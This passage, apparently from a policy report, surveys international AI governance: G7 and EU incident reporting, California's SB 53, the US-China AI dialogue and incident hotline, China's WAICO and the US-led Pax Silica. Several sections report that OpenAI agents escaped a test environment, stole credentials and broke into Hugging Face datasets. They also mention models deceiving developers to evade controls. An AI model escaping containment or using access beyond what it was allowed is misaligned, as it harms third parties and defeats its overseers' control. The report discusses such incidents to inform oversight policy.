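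OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions overreach. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Mistral is absent from the G7 scheme, but its signature on the code suggests that it is willing to disclose. Meta and xAI, by contrast, seem to object to at least some common rules.

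California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and it requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

| | G7 framework | EU AI Act and code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Nobody | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Developers of frontier models |
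| Deadline for reporting an incident | None | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Heaviest penalty | Removal from the OECD's list | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The EU's deadlines apply only to the first report. After that, the developer must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, looked for published procedures for such reporting in November 2025 and found none at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, although both companies had signed the code by then. SB 53 should have narrowed this gap, because it requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to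 critical incidents.

A $1 million fine is small for a company that earns billions, so California relies more on embarrassment and the threat of tougher laws. But the state keeps the incident reports confidential and is due to publish only an anonymous summary each year from 2027. The EU's reports also go to officials.

European rules seem to influence what companies do elsewhere. Hersey (2025) noted in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that companies often cited EU legislation in their G7 filings as informing how they govern AI. If that is right, a binding rule in one large market has achieved some of what a voluntary scheme across many countries was meant to achieve.

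### One break-in under three definitions

Even where reporting is mandatory, reports are hard to compare across borders because each authority defines an incident differently, as the break-in at Hugging Face shows.

SB 53, as enacted, recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, theft of a model and loss of control over one, count only if they cause death or injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Agents that stole credentials and opened five datasets fall far short of that threshold. The fourth kind is a model that deceives its own developer to get round its controls, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. It is an open legal question whether escaping a test environment qualifies. OpenAI could plausibly have concluded that it did not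 have to report anything to California.

In Europe, the developer would probably have to report the same event. The code gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. It is less clear whether this requirement would apply if the models involved were not yet available in Europe.

The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm, for instance to health, rights or property. The break-in meets this definition, but if Hugging Face had stopped the agents at its outer defences, the OECD would call the event a hazard, meaning something that could plausibly have led to an incident.

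A researcher comparing official figures might therefore find the break-in in the European count but not the Californian one. If Europe recorded more incidents than California, nobody could tell whether its AI was more dangerous or its definition of an incident was wider. A government that received a foreign warning would have similar trouble judging how serious it was.

In early 2025 the OECD released a partial remedy, a common format for incident reports. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes it as a step towards reporting that works across countries and serves both voluntary and compulsory schemes. Its 29 criteria cover matters such as what happened, which system was involved, who was harmed and how badly. California and the EU could each keep their own threshold for compulsory reports, because anyone could sort the shared records by severity and type of harm. If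 someone filed the Hugging Face entry, the format would make it look the same in both places.

The OECD cannot make anybody file a report, but it runs both the incident format and the G7 questionnaire, so it could ask companies to list the past year's incidents in that format. Version 2.0 of the questionnaire instead asks whether a company shares incident reports, with whom and how. OpenAI has called for changes to the Californian law, according to its *Pacing our model development*.

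### Reasons for silence

Companies cite trade secrets and security, among other reasons, for publishing so little. In its filing, OpenAI says it describes its training data only at a high level because of trade secrets. Security is a stronger reason where test results could help an attacker. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Microsoft promises to publish test results while taking care to limit that risk and protect commercially sensitive information.

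Fear of liability is a less public motive, since a frank account of a failure can become evidence in a lawsuit and the OECD makes each filer solely responsible for what it submits. The workload matters mainly to small companies, which may have no staff to spare for a long questionnaire. A company whose precautions are weaker than its rivals' also has a reason to oppose any format that makes comparison easy.

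*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) acknowledges that a company may keep a promise without publishing evidence of it. But commercial secrecy and security hardly explain why a filing omits the number of serious incidents in the past year, or whether an outsider has checked the company's claims, since neither fact would help a competitor or a terrorist much.

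The usual proposal is for a company to publish a summary and show the underlying test results and incident logs to an outside body with a duty of confidentiality. Financial audits work this way, since the auditor examines the books and the public reads the auditor's opinion. As a small step in this direction, Bogen and colleagues recommend that each filing state which parts have been independently audited, who audited them, when, and what they found. Version 2.0 already lets companies say that they share results confidentially or deal directly with government testing institutes.

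This arrangement answers the objections about secrets and security fairly well, but it answers the one about liability only if the law protects what a company tells its evaluator. It also depends on the evaluator being free to choose what to examine. The researchers who examined OpenAI's break-in had good access, but OpenAI chose which week they looked at. An evaluator who sees only what the company selects cannot vouch for the rest.

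### Évian and the case for enforcement

Tanner and colleagues report that the G7 leaders' texts from their summit in Évian on 15–17 June 2026 did not mention the Hiroshima process, although version 2.0 had launched less than three weeks earlier. The leaders could have used the summit to give the scheme more weight. The summit's AI discussions covered incident sharing, and the leaders met executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral over a working lunch. They adopted nine declarations, but their clearest commitments on AI concerned children, such as adapting chatbots' language to the user's age and acting together against AI-generated images of child abuse.

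Two weeks later Tom Wheeler, a former head of the American telecommunications regulator, published an article for Brookings whose title urged the G7 to accept an offer of AI standards "but make it enforceable". There is a good case for enforcement, because under a voluntary scheme a company that reports frankly exposes failures it could have kept private by staying out. Readers also can't tell a careful company from one that writes well, because nobody checks the answers, so the careful company gains little by taking part. A legal duty to report, backed by inspection, would remove the advantage of staying out and let careful companies benefit from a good report.

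Saeri and colleagues cite evidence from another field that compulsory reporting changes companies' behaviour. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, the companies covered cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. The comparison makes AI reporting look more promising than it is, though, because AI risk has no common unit of measurement like the tonne of carbon dioxide. Making the present questionnaire compulsory without changing it would mostly give the G7 more of the same general answers.

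The G7 also cannot fine anyone. To enforce a common standard, its members would have to write it into their own laws, and the United States prefers to rely on companies' consent. Without such laws, Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers could favour companies with good reports when they buy AI. That would influence a company like Microsoft, which sells to governments around the world, more than one that gives its models away.

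An agreement among the members would cover every leading developer outside China, including Meta and xAI, because all of them are based in G7 countries. Reporting incidents would not delay a company's next model, so the fear of falling behind China is a weak reason not to require it. Incident reports would be the most sensible part to make binding first, because an inspector can check them against the company's own logs. It is much harder to check a company's statement that it takes risk seriously.

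## The US-China dialogue and its channel for AI incidents

Even a binding G7 standard would leave out every developer in China. Official talks between the United States and China could fill part of that gap, and the two governments resumed them in 2026 after a two-year break. They have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but have published only a few sentences about either.

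### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed technical risks and global governance, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to a Chinese state radio report carried in 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with producing that agreement and says the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

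Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed on 19 May that the governments would hold a dialogue. He gave no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", which would include terrorists and criminal gangs, and thought talks could begin within four to eight weeks.

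Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, next met in New York on 20 September, more than two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, and negotiated for 12 hours. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that the Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security, and that Bessent said he wanted "more transparency between the number one and the number two AI powers". The next day Bessent announced an "incident line". According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, he said the two sides still had to agree on what the main dangers were, and gave uncontrollable agents and hackers working for no government as examples.

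Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue and the channel in Washington later that week. Each government then published its own account.

### Two accounts of one agreement

The American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and summarised in Indian Defense News' *US–China Seal $30 Billion Tariff Truce, Launch Super-Intelligence Talks* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

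| Subject | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | They "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| The channel | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
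| The name of the technology | Both countries adopt "super intelligence" | No such point |

The lines are so similar that the two teams probably negotiated them together. Their accounts differed more in May. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out, for example, that the White House mentioned rare earths and China's main statement did not.

The one real disagreement is over Trump's use of "super intelligence" in place of "AI". A Chinese spokesperson said Beijing respects the American choice of term (Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026)). Trump had written that Xi seemed to like the new name, which Beijing neither confirmed nor denied, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. The difference is mostly harmless, but "super intelligence"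 also has an older meaning, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, and a channel for incidents involving that kind of system would have had no incidents to report in 2026. The officials who write the channel's rules will need to state which systems it covers.

According to the Chinese text, the two armed forces will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. That could matter for AI too, since soldiers may be the first to notice an intrusion into a military network. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, added that the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI (Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). The White House's description of the dialogue includes only the vaguer phrase about risks and benefits.

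### Shenzhen and the military understanding

Nine days before the leaders met again, Bessent gave the fullest description yet of the dialogue's purpose. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. This exchange would be new and useful because China is outside the network of testing institutes and has no other official forum for comparing methods with the Americans.

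Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said on American television that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This is the meeting's best-known result, and the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted it among the trip's main achievements.

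The understanding goes further than the one of 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. How much further depends on whether it applies to "any" military decision or only to "major" actions, since Bessent's sentence used both words. A rule about any decision would cover a ship's defences firing at an incoming missile, when there may be no time to ask a human, while a rule about major actions might leave out a swarm of small drones. "Involved" is also a weak word, because it includes an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it. Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* notes that Bessent did not make clear whether the leaders had agreed on a written mechanism or a schedule for further talks.

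American policy fits the looser reading. On 30 September the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that two Senate bills of June 2026 that would protect human judgement in the use of military AI have not passed.

In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin, and the three declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026)). In May, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, had suggested extending the American and Chinese position on human control of nuclear weapons to Russia, Britain and France. He also wanted detailed rules to go with it, since he considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems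 unrealistic.

Trump and Xi are expected to meet again this year, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trump told Fox News that Xi intends to come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

### What a channel has to settle

After the Washington summit, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Little has changed since, at least in public. A working channel needs rules on what triggers a message, who answers it, what it contains and what both sides do next. The governments have addressed only what triggers a message, and only partly.

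Officials have described the incidents that would trigger a message in three ways. In New York the Americans spoke of national security incidents, the Washington texts refer to AI incidents of any kind, and in November Bessent spoke of serious incidents. Existing definitions from elsewhere would not help much. California's law would exclude nearly everything short of a catastrophe, while the OECD's definition is so wide that a duty officer could be overwhelmed by messages about chatbots. For a channel between rivals, it would make more sense to base the trigger on where the system is than on how much damage it has done. An AI agent inside a network in the other country should be enough to warrant a message if nobody has confirmed who controls it.

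Neither government's text names an office to answer messages on the channel. Economic officials have run the talks, and they have the advantage of meeting often. But the person on duty must be able to understand technical evidence at any hour and reach the right company quickly. In the United States, the relevant knowledge is spread across the testing centre CAISI, the intelligence agencies and the companies. A message sent to the Treasury on a Saturday night could wait a day before anyone qualified sees it.

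Deciding what to disclose is easier than it sounds, at least in the first hours. The other side needs to know which of its systems are affected, when the activity began, which network addresses and accounts the agent is using, and whether the agent is still running. None of this reveals how the model works. The model's test results are more sensitive, as is the method of entry, because anyone who learns it can use it. Both could wait for a later report or be left out entirely.

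Finally, both sides need to know what a message commits them to. The receiver could promise to acknowledge it within an hour or two, and the sender could promise to stop the agent and keep its records. Restraint would also help, because the warnings would soon stop if Beijing published every American one as proof of recklessness or Washington answered every Chinese one with sanctions.

### A stray agent on the other side

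If the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July had broken into a Chinese cloud company instead of Hugging Face, the Chinese company would probably have noticed first, as Hugging Face did, and would not have known whose model was responsible. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, about nine days after it began. Until then, nobody in Washington could have sent a warning, because only OpenAI could have alerted them and it had not understood what its own monitoring showed.

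The two governments would therefore have to use the channel to ask about incidents as well as to admit to them. A Chinese official would send the network addresses and ask whether an American developer recognised them. An American official would then have to ask several companies, and since Washington relies on their consent, a quick answer would depend largely on their goodwill. California's reporting law may not have covered this incident. So the channel can't work well on the American side unless the US government first arranges to hear about such incidents itself.

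An honest answer could also be wrong. If the Americans had asked OpenAI on 14 July, the company might have said that it knew of no such activity, and the Americans might have passed that on. Chinese officials who later traced the attack to OpenAI would have had good reason to think that the Americans had lied. It would be safer to reply that nobody has found a connection so far, and to name the companies that have looked.

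Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua University, warned in May that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A government could also launch a deliberate attack and blame a stray agent. No hotline can rule this out, though a government that shuts the agent down within hours and hands over its logs is more believable than one that only apologises. The excuse would also become harder to believe each time a government used it.

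In September Bessent told CNBC that OpenAI's management, not its agents, was responsible for what happened at Hugging Face. If both governments blame companies for such accidents, an official can report one without admitting that the state did anything wrong.

With the roles reversed, Beijing might get an answer from a Chinese developer more quickly, since it regulates its companies more closely. But those companies are wary of admitting failures, and many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight. Somebody in a third country could download one and use it to attack an American hospital, and neither the developer nor the Chinese government would have any record. Washington might blame China anyway, judging by Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen. He told CNBC that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", although the year's best-documented attack by AI agents came from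 an American company. The protocol should distinguish between the country where a model was made and the country where someone is running it, because only the second can switch it off.

### Calls that nobody answered

Some American commentators have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. A more recent comparison is the telephone link for crises between the American and Chinese defence ministries. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in early 2023, the US Secretary of Defense, Lloyd Austin, tried to use the link, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now studies AI safety with the research organisation GovAI, thinks an AI hotline could go unused in the same way if an incident is politically sensitive.

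Beijing has also suspended whole dialogues, stopping military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Contacts had shrunk earlier too, after NATO bombed China's embassy in Belgrade and after an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese jet. Refusing to talk is an easy way to show anger, so a channel between political leaders is most likely to fail during the kind of crisis it was built for.

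Technical staff may find it easier to stay in touch. Bessent has said that he wants "constant communications" and not only emergency calls, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. This would improve on the military link, because people who exchange routine messages every week don't need special permission to answer one more. Joint or parallel exercises based on imagined incidents, which Xiao suggests, would serve the same purpose and would show before a real emergency whether anyone answers. It would also help to put warnings in writing, so that if nobody takes a call, the other side can still read the attacker's network addresses later.

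Kimmel's other precedent is an agreement that the two countries could not enforce. During Xi's state visit in 2015, they agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. The agreement did not last long. It depended on a government's intent, and neither side trusted the other to judge that. An incident channel avoids this problem if its rules require both sides to stop an AI agent first and argue about its purpose afterwards.

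### Which topics could succeed

Before the September summit, Kimmel asked two groups which topics an official AI safety dialogue could usefully take up. The groups were seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six participants in unofficial AI safety dialogues, where experts meet without representing their governments. Each person rated 12 topics from 1 to 5, once for how likely government talks were to make meaningful progress and once for how much progress would reduce serious risks.

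Both groups mostly thought the topics valuable, but the former officials rated only two of the 12 above 50% for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which the two countries already had an agreement. The other was using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software, which both countries' companies use. The participants in unofficial dialogues were more hopeful about nearly every topic and thought the topics more urgent.

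When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four areas led:

- limiting the help that AI models could give with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- the risks from non-state actors;
- nuclear risk.

Kimmel recommends starting with a working group on the first three, where the two governments' interests mostly align and specialists can discuss technical questions. The group would begin by sharing less sensitive information and share more later. This is sensible, since a terrorist with a biological weapon threatens both countries, and neither would fall behind in AI by making such weapons harder to get.

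The survey is a weak basis for anything more precise. Kimmel chose the participants from his own professional contacts and people they recommended, and only seven were former officials. None of those officials was Chinese, so the survey can't show which topics Beijing thinks feasible. The difference between the groups is still believable, because people who have watched several dialogues collapse naturally expect less of the next one. They may also know more about why such talks fail than about what AI can do.

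Companies and universities hold much of that technical knowledge. Kimmel therefore wants Washington to invite public comments on the AI dialogue, as it did on the new US-China Board of Trade, which handles trade in non-sensitive goods. Inviting comments would cost little, and companies could tell negotiators which safety measures will fail unless the other country adopts them too.

### Washington's case

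The Trump administration opposes global regulation of AI, as its vote against the UN panel showed. Its main argument is that the United States is ahead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump told reporters after the September summit. He put the American lead at a year or more and said the country would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Singapore researchers' estimate for open-weight models suggests a smaller lead.

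After Shenzhen he sounded more open to rules. He said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but he did not say what these were. He also said he would not accept regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The two positions are compatible if the rules he has in mind would not slow American companies. That would allow for a hotline and perhaps shared work on biological weapons, but hardly for a limit on frontier models.

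Bessent makes much the same distinction and regards the race and the rule on military decisions as separate matters. He thinks the best protection against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead of them. This argument is reasonable for computer security, where the side with the better model can find its own weaknesses first, but a larger lead would not prevent an accident in the leading laboratory.

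Some American critics expect Beijing to draw out the talks, give up very little, and gain a reputation for responsibility by attending. They also accuse Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on a rival model's answers to copy its abilities. Beijing calls the accusation groundless. Kimmel accepts several of these complaints but replies that they concern other disputes, and that both countries would still have an interest in reducing some dangers even if the critics were right about everything else. He concedes that Washington, too, may sometimes want to talk without acting.

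### Beijing's case

Xi has said publicly that AI must always remain under human control, and that the two countries should learn from each other in AI instead of guarding against each other (Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*). Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. But Xi's remarks in Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents* suggest otherwise, since he spoke of a responsibility to manage the technology as well as develop it.

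Chinese officials seem to rank the risks differently from Americans. Bessent's lists start with agents that nobody can control and non-state actors who might get hold of powerful models. Chinese officials speak more often of misuse, and they discuss development alongside safety. When American executives called for slower progress, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fear-mongering". Sun's list of subjects for cooperation includes loss of control, but also deepfakes, employment, climate change and public health.

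The difference should not be exaggerated. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank in Beijing, warned in May that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and that only China and the United States could lead an effective response. Its experts do not speak for the government, but AI Safety China considers their views influential in the Chinese debate. China's ambassador in Washington wanted the two countries to "check brakes before setting off". However, the two countries may use the same words for different aims. Kimmel notes that Xi's call for "secure and controllable" AI could mean protecting its users or protecting Chinese technology from foreign interference.

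Many in China suspect that American talk of safety is meant to hold their country back. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports exchanging incident reports and test methods, but only if both sides contribute. She writes that China would not accept "being folded passively into" rules the United States had written alone. She also wants developing countries to take part, an aim Beijing is pursuing through its new AI cooperation organisation. A plan that asked China to declare its computing power and pause training could look like containment, even if it was sincerely meant.

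Kimmel sees a parallel in nuclear weapons, where China appears to be trying to catch up before it negotiates any limits. If Beijing thinks about AI the same way, it resists openness because it doesn't want to accept limits while it is behind, whereas Washington resists because it doesn't want to give away its lead. In that case, the usual American worry that compliance could not be verified is only part of the difficulty, because neither side has yet shown that it wants an agreement.

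### Chips and the talks

The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips, and Chinese negotiators have little reason to treat this as separate from the dialogue. The best chip China may buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent calls second-tier. He says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they try to build their own chips. Some have instead rented computing power from data centres abroad, where they can use chips they could not import.

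On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department also moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence for such chips if they will go to data centres that supply these companies with significant computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on the day of the meeting, which still went ahead. This suggests that the two governments can keep export controls separate from their dialogue when they want to.

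Experts disagree about whether export controls belong in the AI dialogue. Kimmel thinks they should stay in the economic talks, where officials already discuss them. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the September talks on AI had left them out. Cai objects to the thinking behind such controls. She warns against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models and cloud services, which include rented computing power, as security threats. A commentary on the Beijing summit from her centre at Fudan University begins by discussing chips.

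Kimmel is right about the incident channel. A warning about a stray agent is as useful to a country under export controls as to any other, and if the channel had to wait for a settlement on chips, it might never open. Beijing could still suspend it in retaliation for the next restriction, as it has suspended other talks in disputes over Taiwan. The trade truce between the two countries is also short-lived, since in September their leaders extended it by only two months beyond its 10 November expiry date.

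Cai's objection is much harder to set aside for limits on frontier models. Export controls already slow China. If Washington keeps them while proposing that both countries slow down, Beijing will see the proposal as a further restraint on China. If Washington offers to relax them in exchange for limits it can check, it gives up part of the lead that Trump and Bessent regard as America's best defence. The offer might also be worth less each year, as Chinese companies learn to make their own chips.

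## Two rival clubs: China's AI cooperation organisation and the US-led Pax Silica

Most countries build no frontier models and make no advanced chips, so they depend on others for both. China and the United States now each lead a group that such countries can join. China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) by treaty in Shanghai in July 2026. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a declaration on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips. Governments have joined both mainly for access to technology, and neither group appears to require anyone to test a model or report an incident.

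### A treaty with light duties

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025 at the annual AI conference in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. They included ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Russia, Brazil and others, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Xinhua reported that the total had reached 38 by November. The magazine India's World notes that no Western or strongly Western-aligned country was a founder, and expects none to join. India did not sign in July either.

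Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, goes through the agreement article by article. The agreement covers only civilian AI and aims to make AI available to everyone, widen international cooperation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and deal with AI's risks together. The organisation's tasks include matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, helping members build skills, and aligning their technical standards and rules.

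Members will owe an annual contribution and must give at least a year's notice to leave, but they promise little else. Russia's digital ministry told Kommersant that the agreement is a framework that does not oblige members to use any particular country's models and has no rules on transferring technology. Joint projects will need separate deals, according to Kommersant's *Нейросетям подписали глобальное развитие* (2026).

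A Council of the members will take decisions, and a Secretariat will carry them out. The Council must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide, as long as two thirds of all members attend. If all 38 signatories joined, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes could then pass a decision. China would have no veto under these rules, although it will host the organisation and has by far the largest economy among the signatories.

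The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, and Russia's government accepted it later that month, as Vesti (2026) reported. Klerk.ru (2026) gives 26 November as the date the treaty came into force, but the Russian decree accepting it took effect that day, so the site may have confused the two. Magliveras worries that three ratifications is too low a threshold, because two of the three members could hold a meeting and the organisation would be little more than a bilateral arrangement until others ratified.

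The Council will set members' contributions partly according to their class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The union has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries, so poor members should pay little. WAICO may also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. It may also earn revenue from projects.

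The agreement has a safety aim but hardly any means of achieving it. Russia's ministry expects members to develop common ways of assessing whether AI systems are safe and effective. Magliveras's account lists no inspections, thresholds for dangerous models or duty to warn other members of an accident. An article on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog had argued for a much stronger WAICO, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance, but the founders did not create one. Magliveras thinks the organisation could later adopt binding principles without another treaty, but its members would have to want them.

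### Access, fairness and free models

Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the "Global South", a loose term for poorer countries. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and told the conference the next day that every nation needs a seat at the table, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Any state may apply to join WAICO, whereas the G7 is closed to nearly all states. This makes WAICO attractive to governments that put capacity-building first at the UN.

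Beijing also contrasts its openness with American export controls. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes two paths for governing AI, one led by China and based on open-source technology and development for all, and the other led by the United States and based on controls. The contrast is useful to China because it is the main target of those controls, but other countries that cannot buy the chips they want may still agree with it.

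The most valuable thing China has to offer is probably its open-weight models. foreignaffairsinfo's *Two Symphonies, One World* argues that a poor country choosing a free Chinese model over an expensive American one is making an economic decision before a political one. The political effects come later, once the country's engineers have learned to adapt one family of models and its ministries have built services on them. Changing to another is then expensive, and the supplier's technical practices become the local standard. Adopting countries also get models built to Chinese rules. According to Just Security's *The AI Action Plans*, China checks its models before release for agreement with "core socialist values", and they must refuse questions on subjects such as Tiananmen.

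The US government saw the same opportunity. Just Security notes that the US AI plan of July 2025 supported open models partly for their "geostrategic value". But the plan left the decision to release them to developers, so the government can't give away a model that a company prefers to sell. Chinese companies may also become less open with their models, since participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised saw commercial pressure pushing those companies towards staged releases.

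This kind of diplomacy has a drawback for safety, because a model that no supplier can withdraw also can't be recalled if it turns out to be dangerous.

Countries can download Chinese models without joining WAICO, which is a good reason to doubt how much membership adds. Participants in the same discussion thought China had helped other countries more through its model releases than through diplomatic promises, and some thought WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments. They also complained that few senior officials and few African countries had signed, but these complaints are weaker. Ten of the first 29 signatories were African, and the deputy prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan came to sign, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026).

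The complaint about commitments is fair for now. But a permanent organisation with a budget can do more than a summit, and WAICO will be worth reassessing once the Council has paid for something, such as a training programme or a testing laboratory in a poorer country.

### Pax Silica's members and money

The US State Department runs Pax Silica, whose founding declaration encourages partners to work together on the technology supply chain but does not bind them. The United States, Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed it on 12 December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed, and India joined in February 2026 during the New Delhi AI summit. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* describes Pax Silica as the first time countries have organised around computing power,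 silicon, minerals and energy as shared strategic assets.

Ten partners joined Pax Silica at its second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories in total. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The Netherlands and Taiwan matter more than their size suggests because the chip industry depends on the Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC.

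Members describe their hopes for Pax Silica in commercial terms. According to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the EU wants secure supplies, better coordination with trusted partners and new opportunities for business. Japan's stated aim is stronger supply chains for AI (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”*, 2026). Countries with minerals to sell may hope for investment, and those building data centres may hope for chips.

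The funding so far is modest. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three agreements, each worth between $1 million and $50 million, using money that Congress originally provided under the CHIPS Act, a law to support the chip industry. At most, the three would total $150 million, while a single advanced chip factory costs billions. The first project is a digital platform that records the origin of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals so that customs officers can clear them faster. It will begin in Panama's ports and could later spread to other members.

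Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the group but lists the usual criticisms: it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Several participants Tanner and colleagues heard from also wondered what the group offers without a public plan.

Pax Silica largely leaves out safety, because its supply-chain work is about whether chips arrive rather than what people do with them. At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a separate Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which has more signatories than Pax Silica. They committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A signatory could still test models before their release, since testing need not amount to strict regulation. But a government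 that wanted the group to adopt binding safety rules would now have to explain why it had signed the statement.

### Why access attracts more states than safety

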